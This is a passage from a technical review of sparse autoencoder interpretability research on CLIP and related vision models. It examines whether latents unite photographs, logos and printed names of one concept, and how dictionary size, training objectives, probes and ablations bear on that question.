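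A test of depictions would keep the subject and change the medium, for example by turning a photograph of a Renault into a sketch. A latent that unites depictions should stay active, and a latent for photographs should switch off. The angle, the background and the model of car would stay the same, so they could not explain a change in activation.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) ran the closest existing test of depiction in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They trained SAEs on ImageNet with expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32, then trained linear classifiers to recognise the ImageNet classes from the SAE latents of the original images. They tested the classifiers on new photographs, 50,000 pencil sketches and 30,000 artistic renditions, including paintings, cartoons and sculptures.

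At an expansion factor of 8, a classifier trained on photographs using CLIP's SAE latents correctly labelled 81.9% of ordinary ImageNet test images and 53.8% of sketches. A classifier on CLIP's original output, without an SAE, reached 79.7% and 53.5%. If the dictionary had separate latents for photographs and sketches of every object, the first classifier would have failed on sketches, because it would have learned to use latents that don't activate on them. On artistic renditions, using the SAE lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 55.8% for CLIP and from 75.2% to 66.3% for DINOv2.

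Many latents that help to recognise photographs must therefore also fire on sketches. These latents may represent features such as stripes or long ears, which would help with both, rather than whole objects. This agrees with the overlap between drawing styles that Kempf and colleagues found in an SAE of one size. Sketches and renditions also differ from printed words, which CLIP processes largely in other attention heads.

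Olson and colleagues report that reconstruction improved in a similar way at all three sizes, but their main table gives accuracies only for the factor of 8. If accuracy at 16 and 32 fell on sketches but held steady on photographs, latents in the larger dictionaries would be responding less to sketches. This could happen even though ImageNet has few sketches to learn from, because latents that fit photographs more closely may stop firing on anything else. The SAE would then have no separate latents for sketches and would reconstruct them badly. Testing whether such latents form would require enough sketches in the training images.

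## Training objectives that separate or join depictions

The training objective, like dictionary size, affects whether a latent unites several depictions. In the worked example with common offsets, a dictionary of 300 latents can include either shared concept latents or dedicated ones. If two latents may fire on each image, both arrangements reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the outcome depends on the rest of the training objective. Researchers have studied this choice mostly with images and captions, not with words, logos and photographs.

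### Ordinary SAEs on images and captions

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on the output of CLIP and three other models that place images and text in one space. They used 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each latent $i$ they compared its average activation on images with its average activation on captions:

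$$\text{modality score}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

A latent that fires only on images scores 1, and one that fires only on captions scores 0. In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1. The latents that accounted for most of the reconstruction were almost all specific to images or to captions.

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, call a dictionary modality-split if no latent is active for both an image and a caption. Real SAEs only approach this limit. In an ordinary TopK SAE with 8,192 latents, trained on CLIP embeddings of COCO, Kaushik et al. found 5,364 latents that fired on at least one image and at least one caption among 10,000 test pairs. This is compatible with the clustered scores, because a latent that fires equally strongly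 on 500 images and one caption would be included in this count but have a modality score of 0.998.

A latent can fire only on images even though its decoder direction doesn't separate images from captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each decoder direction as a classifier for telling the two apart, and many did little better than chance, especially in CLIP. They attribute this difference between firing and direction to the step that selects the active latents. Suppose a latent needs a score of 0.25 to be among the most active on an input, and that photographs of surfboards typically score 0.30 and captions about surfboards 0.22. The latent will fire only on the photographs, even though both scores may be far above those of unrelated inputs. Likewise, a latent that fires only on photographs of a car might have a direction that the car's logo and printed name share.

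To find latents that correspond across the two kinds of input, Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced the bridge score. For latents $i$ and $j$ with decoder directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ of length 1, it is

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[z_i(\text{image})\,z_j(\text{caption})\big]\;\langle d_i,d_j\rangle$$

The score is high if latent $i$ fires on images, latent $j$ fires on their captions, and the two latents' directions are similar. One latent for pictures of surfboards had high scores with a cluster of latents for related descriptions.

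The bridge score would also help with depictions, because it doesn't require two latents to fire on the same image. If a researcher paired each photograph of a Renault with an image of the printed name, a photograph latent and a name latent could have a high score. The score would need correcting for how often and how strongly the latents fire, because both raise it, and a common pair can therefore outrank a rarer pair with a closer link. It would also need correcting for the depiction offset, which lowers it. If the photograph latent points along $c+0.5p$ and the name latent along $c+7w$, where $c$, $p$ and $w$ are perpendicular unit vectors for the car, photographs and print, their cosine similarity is only 0.13.

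Papadimitriou and colleagues then checked how much the latents vary between training runs. Five SAEs with 4,096 latents each, trained on SigLIP2 with different seeds, had an average similarity of only 0.16 after one-to-one matching. The average was 0.92 among the 512 most active latents of each run, which carried about 99% of the total activation. Latents for rare subjects such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts were among the remaining, unstable ones, and a latent for one car maker probably would be too.

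The researchers also trained SAEs on seven mixtures of images and captions, from five images per caption to five captions per image. The mixture changed how many latents each kind of input received, but the most active latents stayed similar. The division between images and captions therefore doesn't come from an unbalanced training set.

### Training on image-caption pairs

An ordinary SAE treats every embedding separately, so its loss doesn't depend on which caption belongs to which image. Kaushik and colleagues changed this by training on pairs. If $z$ and $w$ are the latent activations for an image and its caption, they added a group-sparse loss:

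$$\mathcal{L}_{gs}(z,w)=\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

Suppose the image and the caption each activate one latent with strength 1. The sum is 2 if they use different latents and $\sqrt2$, about 1.41, if they use the same one. The ordinary L1 penalty is 2 in both cases.

Their full method also adds a new step, a shared mask, which switches off the same random fifth of the latents for an image and its caption during training. TopK then selects from the same remaining latents for both. The method also gives images and captions separate biases, which can remove an offset that all captions share before any latent has to represent it. The comparisons don't isolate these biases, so some of the improvement may come from them rather than the new loss.

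To test whether images and captions now used the same latents, Kaushik and colleagues classified photographs by their latent activations alone. They computed the activations for each photograph and each class name, then chose the class whose activations had the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. If no latent responded to both images and text, every similarity would be zero and the classification would fail. All the SAEs in the table had 8,192 latents, of which 32 could be active. The data sets have 10, 100 and 1,000 classes.

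| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.657 | 0.418 | 0.303 |
| With group-sparse loss | 0.808 | 0.526 | 0.354 |
| With group-sparse loss and shared mask | 0.842 | 0.554 | 0.373 |
| CLIP embeddings without an SAE | 0.916 | 0.687 | 0.686 |

With the same model, dictionary size and sparsity level, the training objective greatly affected how much the latents for images and captions overlapped. On COCO, the number of latents that fired on both rose from 5,364 to 6,909. The accuracies don't show that each shared latent has one meaning. On ImageNet, more than half of the gap to CLIP's own accuracy remained, though some of that gap would exist without any modality split, because 32 active latents can't capture all the information in an embedding.

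The improvement also depends on the model. On SigLIP2, the full method scored lower than an ordinary SAE on CIFAR-10 (0.906 versus 0.918) but higher on ImageNet (0.481 versus 0.451).

In a smaller experiment that comes close to addressing the question of dictionary size, Kaushik and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with three dictionary sizes and a weaker version of their method.

| Latents | Ordinary, 32 active | Full method, 32 active | Ordinary, 64 active | Full method, 64 active |
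|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.335 | 0.381 | 0.357 | 0.435 |
| 4,096 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.326 | 0.436 |
| 8,192 | 0.295 | 0.361 | 0.304 | 0.399 |

They conclude that size has little effect. But as the dictionary grew fourfold, the ordinary SAEs lost 12% of their accuracy with 32 active latents and 15% with 64, while the full method lost 5% and 8%. Larger dictionaries may separate images from captions more, and training on pairs may slow this. The evidence is thin, since with 16 active latents the ordinary SAE did best at the middle size. Splitting by content could also explain the decline. If a photograph activates a latent for labradors and the class name activates one for dogs, the match gets worse even though both latents respond to images and text.

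### What the theorem proves

Kaushik and colleagues also prove that a larger dictionary with latents shared between images and captions can replace a modality-split one. Suppose that $n$ image-caption pairs have embeddings of length 1, with positive cosine similarity within each pair, and that a split dictionary of $p$ latents rebuilds each embedding exactly from at most $K$ latents. Then some dictionary of $p+n$ latents rebuilds each embedding from at most $K+1$ latents, and every image shares an active latent with its caption.

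The proof changes one image-caption pair at a time. Because the two embeddings have positive similarity, some decoder direction $w_1$ used for the image must have positive cosine similarity with some direction $w_2$ used for the caption. The proof adds to the dictionary a direction $\tilde w$, which is the part of $w_2$ perpendicular to $w_1$. The caption's code can then use $w_1$ and $\tilde w$ instead of $w_2$, so it shares $w_1$ with the image's code.

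Take a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.3, in which the image is exactly $w_1$ and the caption exactly $w_2$. Then

$$w_2=0.3\,w_1+0.954\,\tilde w$$

The caption needs one latent with activation 1 in the split dictionary, but two latents with a total activation of 1.254 in the united one. The united dictionary therefore has a higher L1 penalty, and a TopK SAE has to use another of its $k$ active latents on the caption. The usual training losses favour the split dictionary, even though the united one exists.

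The number of latents is a more serious limit. The theorem might require an extra latent for every image-caption pair. COCO has 330,000 captioned images, so even with one caption each, the total could exceed 338,000 latents, compared with the 8,192 that Kaushik and colleagues trained. With an extra latent for every pair, an image and its caption can overlap even if no latent covers a concept across many images. Smaller united dictionaries may well exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

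The proof also assumes only that a pair has positive similarity. Images of two unrelated printed words have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 in CLIP, so the same construction would give them a shared latent. A split dictionary therefore doesn't rule out shared structure in the embeddings. Whether CLIP has a unit for the shared concept is a separate question.

### Keeping broad latents in large dictionaries

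Other methods don't need pairs. They are meant to stop narrow latents from replacing broad ones, which would also protect a latent that unites depictions.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, have to reconstruct each activation several times, using only part of the dictionary each time. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the reconstruction loss as

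$$\sum_{m}c_m\|x-\hat x_m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat x_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents and $c_m$ is a weight. The first latents must work without the later ones, so they tend to be general.

The worked example shows how strongly a loss that includes a smaller reconstruction can favour merged latents. Suppose there are 300 latents for 100 concepts, and training minimises the sum of two losses, one using only the first 100 latents and the other using all 300. If every latent is dedicated to one depiction of one concept, any 100 of them cover only a third of the images, and the two losses are 0.870 and 0.109, which total 0.979. If the first 100 are merged latents and later ones add the common offsets, the losses are 0.268 and 0.140, which total 0.408. A merged latent also can't stop firing on logos when a logo latent appears, because the reconstruction from the first 100 latents still depends on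 it.

The result hardly depends on whether depictions share offsets across concepts. If each concept had its own offsets, the 200 later latents could correct only two of the three depictions, and the total would be 0.451, still far below 0.979. A Matryoshka SAE could therefore keep a united latent in either case. The group sizes do matter, because if the smallest group had room for 300 dedicated latents, nesting would no longer preserve the merged ones.

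Peter and Søgaard trained nested SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B, with sizes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. Each training step took about 1.25 times as long as for an ordinary SAE. The nested SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs cut down to the same sizes, but their latents were less interpretable. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead builds the levels into the network, with a small general SAE above several specialised ones.

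*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses the same name for a different design, which nests the number of active latents rather than the dictionary. The SAE reconstructs each CLIP embedding from its most active latent or two, then from the top 4, the top 8 and so on, with the whole dictionary available every time. No fixed group of latents has to cover all images alone, so the protection in the worked example doesn't apply here.

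On ImageNet, Zaigrajew and colleagues obtained nearly perfect reconstruction, with 0.2% to 0.7% of the variance unexplained, but 17% to 25% of the latents were active on an average image, which leaves many to interpret for each image. When Kaushik and colleagues limited one of these SAEs to 32 active latents, it scored 0.166 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.418 for the ordinary SAE. The limit puts it at a disadvantage because its training covered much larger numbers of active latents, but the result provides no evidence that this kind of nesting joins images with captions.

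Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, left the dictionary as it was and added a penalty calculated over a whole batch of inputs. Let $\|Z_i\|_2$ be the square root of the sum of latent $i$'s squared activations over the batch, and let $j(i)$ be the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to that of $i$, with cosine similarity $\rho_i$ (set to zero if negative). For $n$ latents the penalty is

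$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i^2\big(\|Z_i\|_2+\|Z_{j(i)}\|_2\big)$$

One latent that fires with strength 1 on 300 images has a norm of $\sqrt{300}$, about 17. Three latents that each fire on 100 images at the same strength have norms that add up to 30. An L1 penalty would be 300 in both cases, so only the batch penalty is higher for the split. The factor $\rho_i^2$ keeps the batch penalty from applying to latents that point in unrelated directions.

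Jin and colleagues used Chanin and colleagues' first-letter tasks for splitting and absorption to test SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Their Matryoshka SAE nested parts of the dictionary. The table gives averages over five training runs with 95% confidence intervals. The last column measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the reconstruction replaces the original activations (1 is perfect).

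| | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (BatchTopK) | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.9597 |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.9628 |

Both methods greatly reduced absorption, though Matryoshka training also slightly reduced fidelity. Their effect on splitting is much less certain. The averages work out to about 2.5 extra latents across all 26 letters for the ordinary SAE and about one for C2R, and their confidence intervals overlap.

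Comparing every pair of latents at every step of C2R training would be too slow, so Jin and colleagues compared them within random blocks of 8,192, once every five steps. They describe the remaining added computing time as negligible. A stronger penalty made the reconstruction worse. They warn that the method may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

That warning is serious for printed words. In the worked example, the dedicated latents for one concept have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so the penalty applies with a weight of 0.64. If the print component is seven times as long as the concept component, a photograph latent and the matching name latent have a similarity of 0.13 and a weight of 0.016, while two latents for different printed names have a similarity of 0.98. The penalty would then act on the latents for "Renault" and "Citroën" in print and have almost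 no effect on those for a printed name and the car it names. The SAE's bias might remove much of the print component first, but this would need checking before anyone used C2R to study depictions.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses matching pursuit to select an SAE's latents one at a time. An ordinary encoder scores all latents at once against the original activation. The matching pursuit encoder selects the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. For a logo with activation $c+0.5d_2$, it would select a latent along $c$ first and then one along $d_2$.

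This doesn't protect the broad latent in every dictionary. If a dictionary also has a latent along $c+0.5d_2$, that latent fits the logo better than $c$ does, by 1.118 to 1. The encoder will select it first, leaving no residual, and the latent for $c$ will stay inactive. Any protection must therefore come from the directions the SAE learns with this encoder.

Costa and colleagues tested those directions on artificial data with 20 features. Eleven were parents, and three of those had three children each. Two ordinary types of SAE showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but made siblings point away from each other more than they should. Matching pursuit recovered both the parent-child and sibling relationships as long as the siblings weren't too similar. Beyond that point, its recovery of both relationships got worse at first, and then mainly its recovery of the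 sibling relationships.

On COCO embeddings from CLIP, matching pursuit gave a much flatter distribution of modality scores than ordinary SAEs did, with many latents in the middle. Costa and colleagues suggest that the first few latents capture what is specific to images or captions, and later ones capture the shared content. For a printed name, a general latent for print might come first, followed by one for the car. A score near 0.5 doesn't prove that a latent captures shared content, because a latent that fires on pictures of dogs and captions about tractors would have the same score.

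Matching pursuit searches the dictionary once for each active latent, so 32 active latents take 32 searches, while an ordinary encoder needs only one. Its decoder directions were also more similar to each other across the whole dictionary than those of ordinary SAEs, although latents that fired together had more distinct directions. The greater overall similarity would make it harder to trace a latent from one dictionary size to another by cosine similarity.

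### From captions to depictions

Captions are an imperfect stand-in for logos and printed words because CLIP's image and text encoders place their outputs in separate regions of the shared space. Training doesn't have to close this gap, since the loss depends on differences between image-caption similarities and doesn't change if an offset lowers them all equally. Photographs, logos and images of words all pass through the image encoder, so the offset between them may be smaller. If it is, the caption results overstate the tendency to split.

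They could also understate it. CLIP's training compares images directly with captions but never compares a photograph with a logo, so those two can become similar only through captions they share. Materzyńska and colleagues found that photographs matched typed class names far better than they matched images of the same names, so a printed word may be harder to unite with a photograph than a caption is. Captions can also be compared with images only at the shared output, while depictions can be compared with each other at every layer of the image encoder.

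The method of Kaushik and colleagues could be adapted by replacing each image-caption pair with a photograph, a logo and a printed name of the same thing. If latent $i$ has activations $p_i$, $l_i$ and $w_i$ on the three images, the extra loss would be

$$\lambda\sum_i\sqrt{p_i^2+l_i^2+w_i^2}$$

The three images would share a mask, and each depiction could have its own bias. The groups should use different photographs and typefaces so that the SAE can't match the images by background or colour.

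In the worked example with common offsets and two active latents per image, this loss would slightly favour a united latent. With $\lambda=0.05$, the total loss for the three images is 0.159 with one concept latent and shared offset latents, and 0.166 with dedicated latents. Without the extra term, both losses are zero. With the L1 penalty used earlier, the dedicated latents have the lower loss, 0.109 per image against 0.145. The activations are the same in all three cases, so the change in which dictionary is better comes only from the objective.

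A latent united in this way is weaker evidence about the model than one that an ordinary SAE finds, because the researcher has supplied the information that the three images belong together and the loss penalizes representing them separately. Some overlap in the activations is still necessary. If only one latent may fire on each image and the three activations are perpendicular, no value of $\lambda$ gives a merged latent a lower loss than dedicated ones. At the cosine similarity of 0.8 in the worked example, the merged latent has the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.37. With a similarity of 0.1 and activations of the same length, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 1.9.

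Researchers should therefore train with several values of $\lambda$ and record where the latents unite, since a union that needs only a weak penalty implies more overlap. Shuffled groups, which mix depictions of different concepts, would provide a baseline. If a photograph of a Renault, the logo of a bank and the printed word "pizza" also shared a latent at the same $\lambda$, the overlap would have nothing to do with the concept. For some brands, the SAE should see only unpaired images, so that the loss does not depend on which photograph, logo and name belong together.

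## Whether the united concept belongs to the model or to the method

Suppose a researcher trains SAEs of several sizes, with several seeds at each size, and finds that the small SAEs have one latent for French cars while the large ones have three, which fire on photographs, logos and printed names. This still leaves open what CLIP itself represents. The united latent may be an artefact of having too few latents, or the three narrow ones may be an artefact of the sparsity objective. CLIP may also represent both the concept and its depictions. Or there may be no single correct set of latents, and different sets may suit different purposes.

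### Arguments for the four positions

The case against the united latent starts from Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return a model's true features. If CLIP has separate features for the photograph, the logo and the name, an SAE with only one latent to spare may average them, as in hedging. But if the three activations are perpendicular and of length 1, then under the loss from the worked example, a single latent along their average lowers the total loss on the three images by 0.83, while one along just one of them lowers it by 0.90. The averaged latent is better only if the activations have a pairwise cosine similarity above about 0.04.

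A united latent is therefore evidence of some overlap, though perhaps very little. In 768 dimensions, the width of the activations in one common CLIP model, the cosine similarities between random directions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.036. Enough overlap for one merged latent could arise by chance. Chance would not explain a pattern across many brands, because photographs of a Renault would be as likely to merge with a bank's logo as with Renault's own.

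The opposite argument is that the larger dictionary causes the split. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination, so the same square activates only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but the network still has only six features. A latent for "logo of a French car" could be a combination of the same kind. Dorrell likewise concludes that splitting is probably not evidence against hierarchies in a network, since the SAE objective splits them anyway.

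The training objective may also fragment visual concepts across the parts of an image. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that SAEs treat image patches as independent, although patches in natural images are not. Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, models the dependencies between patches. It recovered concepts in synthetic data better than standard SAEs, with an average win rate of 96% across four variants, and gave more interpretable latents for DINOv2. However, its reconstruction was poorer, mostly in fine spatial detail. These results support the general claim that an objective can split a single concept, but they concern patches within an image, not a word, a logo and a photograph of the same thing.

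The training objective can't create a useful split unless the activations differ. If a photograph, a logo and a printed name produced identical activations, three latents would reconstruct them no better than one. A repeatable split by depiction therefore shows that the layer distinguishes the depictions, and a repeatable union shows that their representations overlap.

The main argument that both levels are real is that a model with a concept direction and depiction offsets has both properties. But any three vectors have an average and three deviations from it, which weakens the argument. For three unrelated, perpendicular activations of length 1, the average has length 0.58 and each deviation has length 0.82. In the worked example, the lengths are 1.04 and 0.41. For the argument to hold, the shared part has to be larger than it is for groups of unrelated images, and there should be some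 sign that CLIP uses it.

The remaining position is to stop looking for a correct set. Leask and colleagues call units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic, meaning that they can't be broken down further. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives such a set, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose one for the task. Someone searching a photo archive for a brand would want the united latent, while someone protecting CLIP from misleading labels would want a separate latent for printed names, which they could switch off without affecting how CLIP handles photographs.

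This is sound practical advice, but it doesn't establish that no privileged units exist. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain about that, and they studied only two language models. Units can also be judged by their effect within the model, not only by their usefulness to the researcher, because later layers of CLIP respond to some directions more than others. If those layers respond to the shared component in the same way whether it comes from a photograph, a logo or a name, that component has a role in the model that doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary.

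### Why the split alone cannot decide

In one imaginary model, the three activations are $c+0.5\,d_k$, as in the worked example. In a second, they have the same length as in the first, 1.118, but are perpendicular to each other, so there is no shared concept direction. A dictionary with a dedicated latent for each depiction has a loss of 0.109 in both models, because a dedicated latent's loss depends only on the activation's length. The latents also fire on the same images in both, so a table of counts like the one for latents A, B and C would be identical.

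The decoder directions, however, would differ. Any two of the three have a cosine similarity of 0.8 in the first model, as in the worked example, and 0 in the second. A value of 0.8 is more than 20 standard deviations above what random directions in 768 dimensions would give. In the first model, the average of the three directions has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to $c$, so the researcher could recover the concept direction almost exactly from the divided latents.

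CLIP's embeddings share a mean vector, which makes even unrelated images look similar. An SAE's bias can absorb this mean, but some of it may remain in the decoder. The table shows what would happen if a common vector of length 2 (an invented value) remained in every decoder direction. It assumes that concepts are perpendicular and that all photographs share one offset.

| French-car photograph latent compared with | With the common vector | After removing it |
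|---|---|---|
| French-car logo latent | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Photograph latent for another concept | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Logo latent for another concept | 0.76 | 0.00 |

A similarity of 0.8 before centring would not show that two latents are related, since unrelated latents reach it too. Even after centring, the researcher should compare the result with those for latents of other concepts, including close ones such as German cars. A photograph latent and a logo latent might be similar only because both concern cars.

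Printed names are harder to compare because the similarity is so low. The 0.13 calculated earlier for a photograph latent and a name latent is well above chance for a pair chosen in advance, but the best match among 49,152 random directions would typically reach about 0.15. The researcher should therefore first choose the pair by what the latents fire on, then compare their directions. Subtracting the average over many printed words, as Goh and colleagues did, would remove most of the print component but not the part due to the name's spelling.

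High similarity can also have a trivial cause. Most photographs of a Renault show its badge, so a latent for the photographs may include a component for the logo. Covering the badges and any lettering in the photographs would rule out this explanation.

### Probes that cross depictions

A probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations. The researcher would train one to separate photographs of French cars from photographs of other cars, then apply it unchanged to logos and printed names. If all photographs share an offset, both classes contain it, so the probe learns the concept direction and also works on the other depictions. If each concept has its own offsets, a probe along the French-car photograph direction still gives the logos a score of 0.89, against 1.12 for the photographs and 0 for unrelated images. In the model without a shared direction, the logos score 0.

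The fair test of the probe is whether it scores French makers' names higher than other makers' names, because a new depiction can shift all the scores at once. If the probe's direction contains just 5% of the direction common to printed words, a print component of length 7 adds 0.35 to every printed word's score. A fixed cut-off might then class all printed words as French cars, whether their ranking was meaningless or perfectly correct.

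The sketch test by Olson and colleagues was of this kind. Their classifier on CLIP's original output lost about a third of its accuracy between photographs and sketches. With a ResNet, an older type of image network, trained only on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 28.8%. Transfer from photographs to sketches therefore depends on the model. It does not require captions, since DINOv2 learned without them and reached 62.2% on sketches. A sketch keeps the outline of its object, which may explain much of the transfer. A car's printed name does not look like the car, so transfer from photographs to names would be much stronger evidence of a shared concept.

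Successful transfer would show that the layer contains a direction related to the concept in several depictions, but not that later layers use it. The direction might also combine broader properties, such as "car" and "France", so the comparison needs Italian cars and French cheeses as well as unrelated images.

A probe trained on photographs could fail on logos or names even if the model has a shared direction for all three. The probe learns whatever best separates its training images, which may be the shape of a bonnet or a headlight, and it could give little weight to the shared direction. Training on photographs and logos together, then testing on names, would reduce this problem because the shape of a headlight doesn't help to classify a logo.

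### CLIP's own classifier

CLIP classifies an image by choosing the most similar caption from a list with entries such as "A photo of a Renault". Each caption's vector therefore works like a probe that researchers don't have to train, and unlike an ordinary probe, it is a direction that the model uses.

A photograph, a logo and a printed name can all raise the score of the same caption without being similar to each other. Let $a$ be a direction for the car's appearance and $s$ a perpendicular direction for the spelling of its name, and suppose that the caption's vector is

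$$t=\frac{a+s}{\sqrt2}$$

A photograph along $a$ and a printed name along $s$ each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the caption, but 0 to each other. Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, so CLIP could well have learned to match spelling this way.

A caption that avoids the name would be a better test. If the printed word "Renault" raised the score of "a car made in France" more than other makers' names did, matching letters could not explain it. The researcher would need several such captions, and names that don't sound French. A positive result would show that the image encoder links the written name to something about its meaning, but not whether one unit or several produce that link.

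### Removing and adding the shared component

To find out whether later layers use a shared direction, the researcher has to change it and observe the output. If $g$ is an estimate of the direction, with length 1, removing it changes an activation $x$ to

$$x'=x-(x\cdot g)\,g$$

The estimate should leave out one depiction. In the first imaginary model, suppose that $g$ points along the average of the photograph and logo activations. Removing $g$ takes away 89% of the concept component from the printed name, even though the name was not used in the estimate. In the second model, the same operation leaves the printed name unchanged.

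The researcher would do this in an intermediate layer and measure the change in caption scores separately for photographs, logos and names. The test would add nothing at the final embedding, because simple arithmetic gives the change in each score there. For printed words, the layer should also be in the second half of the network, because in earlier layers hardly any information about the words has reached the token for the whole image.

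If removing the shared component lowers the correct caption's score for the word, the logo and the photograph, and removing another concept's direction doesn't, then later layers depend on the shared component. This would be the best evidence that the united concept belongs to the model. A null result would be weaker evidence against it, because later attention heads might restore the information from other image patches.

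Another test is to add the component to unrelated images. If this makes CLIP more likely to classify a photograph of a dog, a bank's logo and the printed word "table" as French cars, the direction is enough to change the output for all three kinds of image. But an added vector can be much stronger than any that occurs naturally, so its strength should stay within the range that real images produce.

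### Interventions so far

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) were the first to intervene systematically on latents in CLIP's image encoder. They trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on each layer's activations. In each intervention, they set one latent to a chosen strength on all patches and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed across a vocabulary of 5,000 words.

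Their steerability score is roughly the sum of the squared changes in probability. A latent that spreads all the probability equally over $n$ words scores about $1/n$. Of 12,000 latents tested in the last layer, 1,322 scored above 0.10, which corresponds to ten words or fewer. About 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word. A "dragon" latent did this, while an "apache" latent spread the probability over words such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue".

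Some of the other latents had little or no effect, and some affected hundreds or thousands of words. Joseph and colleagues suggest that these latents may not matter to the output, may work only together with others, or may represent something the vocabulary has no word for. A latent can therefore activate on a clear set of images without clearly affecting the classifier.

They set the strength to 150, above which nothing changed. At that strength the added direction probably overwhelms the rest of the image, so the score mostly reflects which captions the decoder direction resembles. The score could still help after a split. If the latents for photographs, logos and printed names all raised the score for "Renault", their directions would have a common effect on the output even though they never fire on the same image. Joseph and colleagues did not measure effects separately for each kind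 of depiction, and they used only one dictionary size.

Their experiment on printed labels comes closer. They looked for latents in the last layer that fired more strongly when they added misleading words to photographs, and included others with similar decoder directions, for a total of 495, about 1% of the dictionary. Switching these latents off raised accuracy on three sets of photographs with misleading printed labels, from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 percentage points.

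Most of what these latents contribute is therefore unnecessary for recognising photographs. But CLIP could still have latents that unite a word with its object. Joseph and colleagues selected latents by their average response to added text across many images. A general latent for print would respond to all of them, but a latent for pizza as both a word and a food would respond only when the added word was "pizza", so the selection would probably miss it.

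The effect of removing a latent can also depend on the SAE's seed. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a latent from DINOv2 or SigLIP, then separately removed its closest match from an SAE trained with a different seed. A pair passed if the squared length of the difference between the two output changes was at most a quarter of the squared length of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed in the three main settings, compared with almost none in the controls. At the same layer of DINOv2, 70% passed with 3,072 latents and 41% with 6,144. The effects of latents may therefore be less repeatable in larger SAEs, but this comparison covers only two sizes.

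Li also tried replacing one latent with up to eight from the other SAE, which should work if the other SAE had split it. In SigLIP, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,057 to 1,058 out of 2,560, so clean splits explain little of the difference between seeds. The same test could compare SAEs of different sizes. In the worked example, removing all three dedicated latents instead of the merged one gives an error of 0.155 at the layer, within Li's limit of 0.25. Removing only the photograph latent gives 0.72. The error in the output could be larger if later layers respond strongly to the offsets. In one of Li's pairs, the error was 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 in the output.

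Another way to work out a latent's role is to examine the model's weights instead of the examples that activate the latent. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated which output words each decoder direction favours in the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and how it affects attention in the next layer. They then checked the predictions by removing latents. Removing one that favoured a coherent group of words changed the score of its top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing a control latent of similar size, active at the same position in the text, changed it by about 0.1 or less. Tests on CLIP need similar controls because removing any large vector can disturb the output.

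Liu and Deng argue that splitting can hide a latent's role. Suppose a larger SAE replaces a latent that has decoder vector $x$ with two latents that have vectors $\alpha x$ and $(1-\alpha)x$. If a later attention head responds to $x$ with a score of 1, it responds to the two parts with scores of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$, neither part would pass a threshold of 0.6, although together they do the same job as the original latent. Liu and Deng suggest this as one possible reason why fewer latents passed their attention thresholds in Llama, whose SAEs were twice as large as those for the bigger Gemma model. They did not measure this effect, and their calculations normalise each decoder vector, which would cancel a simple change in length.

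Their algebra also describes two latents that fire together, but latents divided by depiction fire on different images, so any dilution would come from the offsets added to $c$. If a later layer responds to $c$, a photograph latent along $c+0.5\,d_1$, scaled to length 1, produces 89% of the response that $c$ alone would. A name latent along $c+7w$, where $w$ is the print direction, produces only 14% at the same length, so a threshold could easily discard it. Averaging effects over all images would further reduce the apparent importance of each narrow latent, since each fires on only one depiction. A fair comparison with the united latent would remove all three narrow latents together and report the effects on photographs, logos and names separately.
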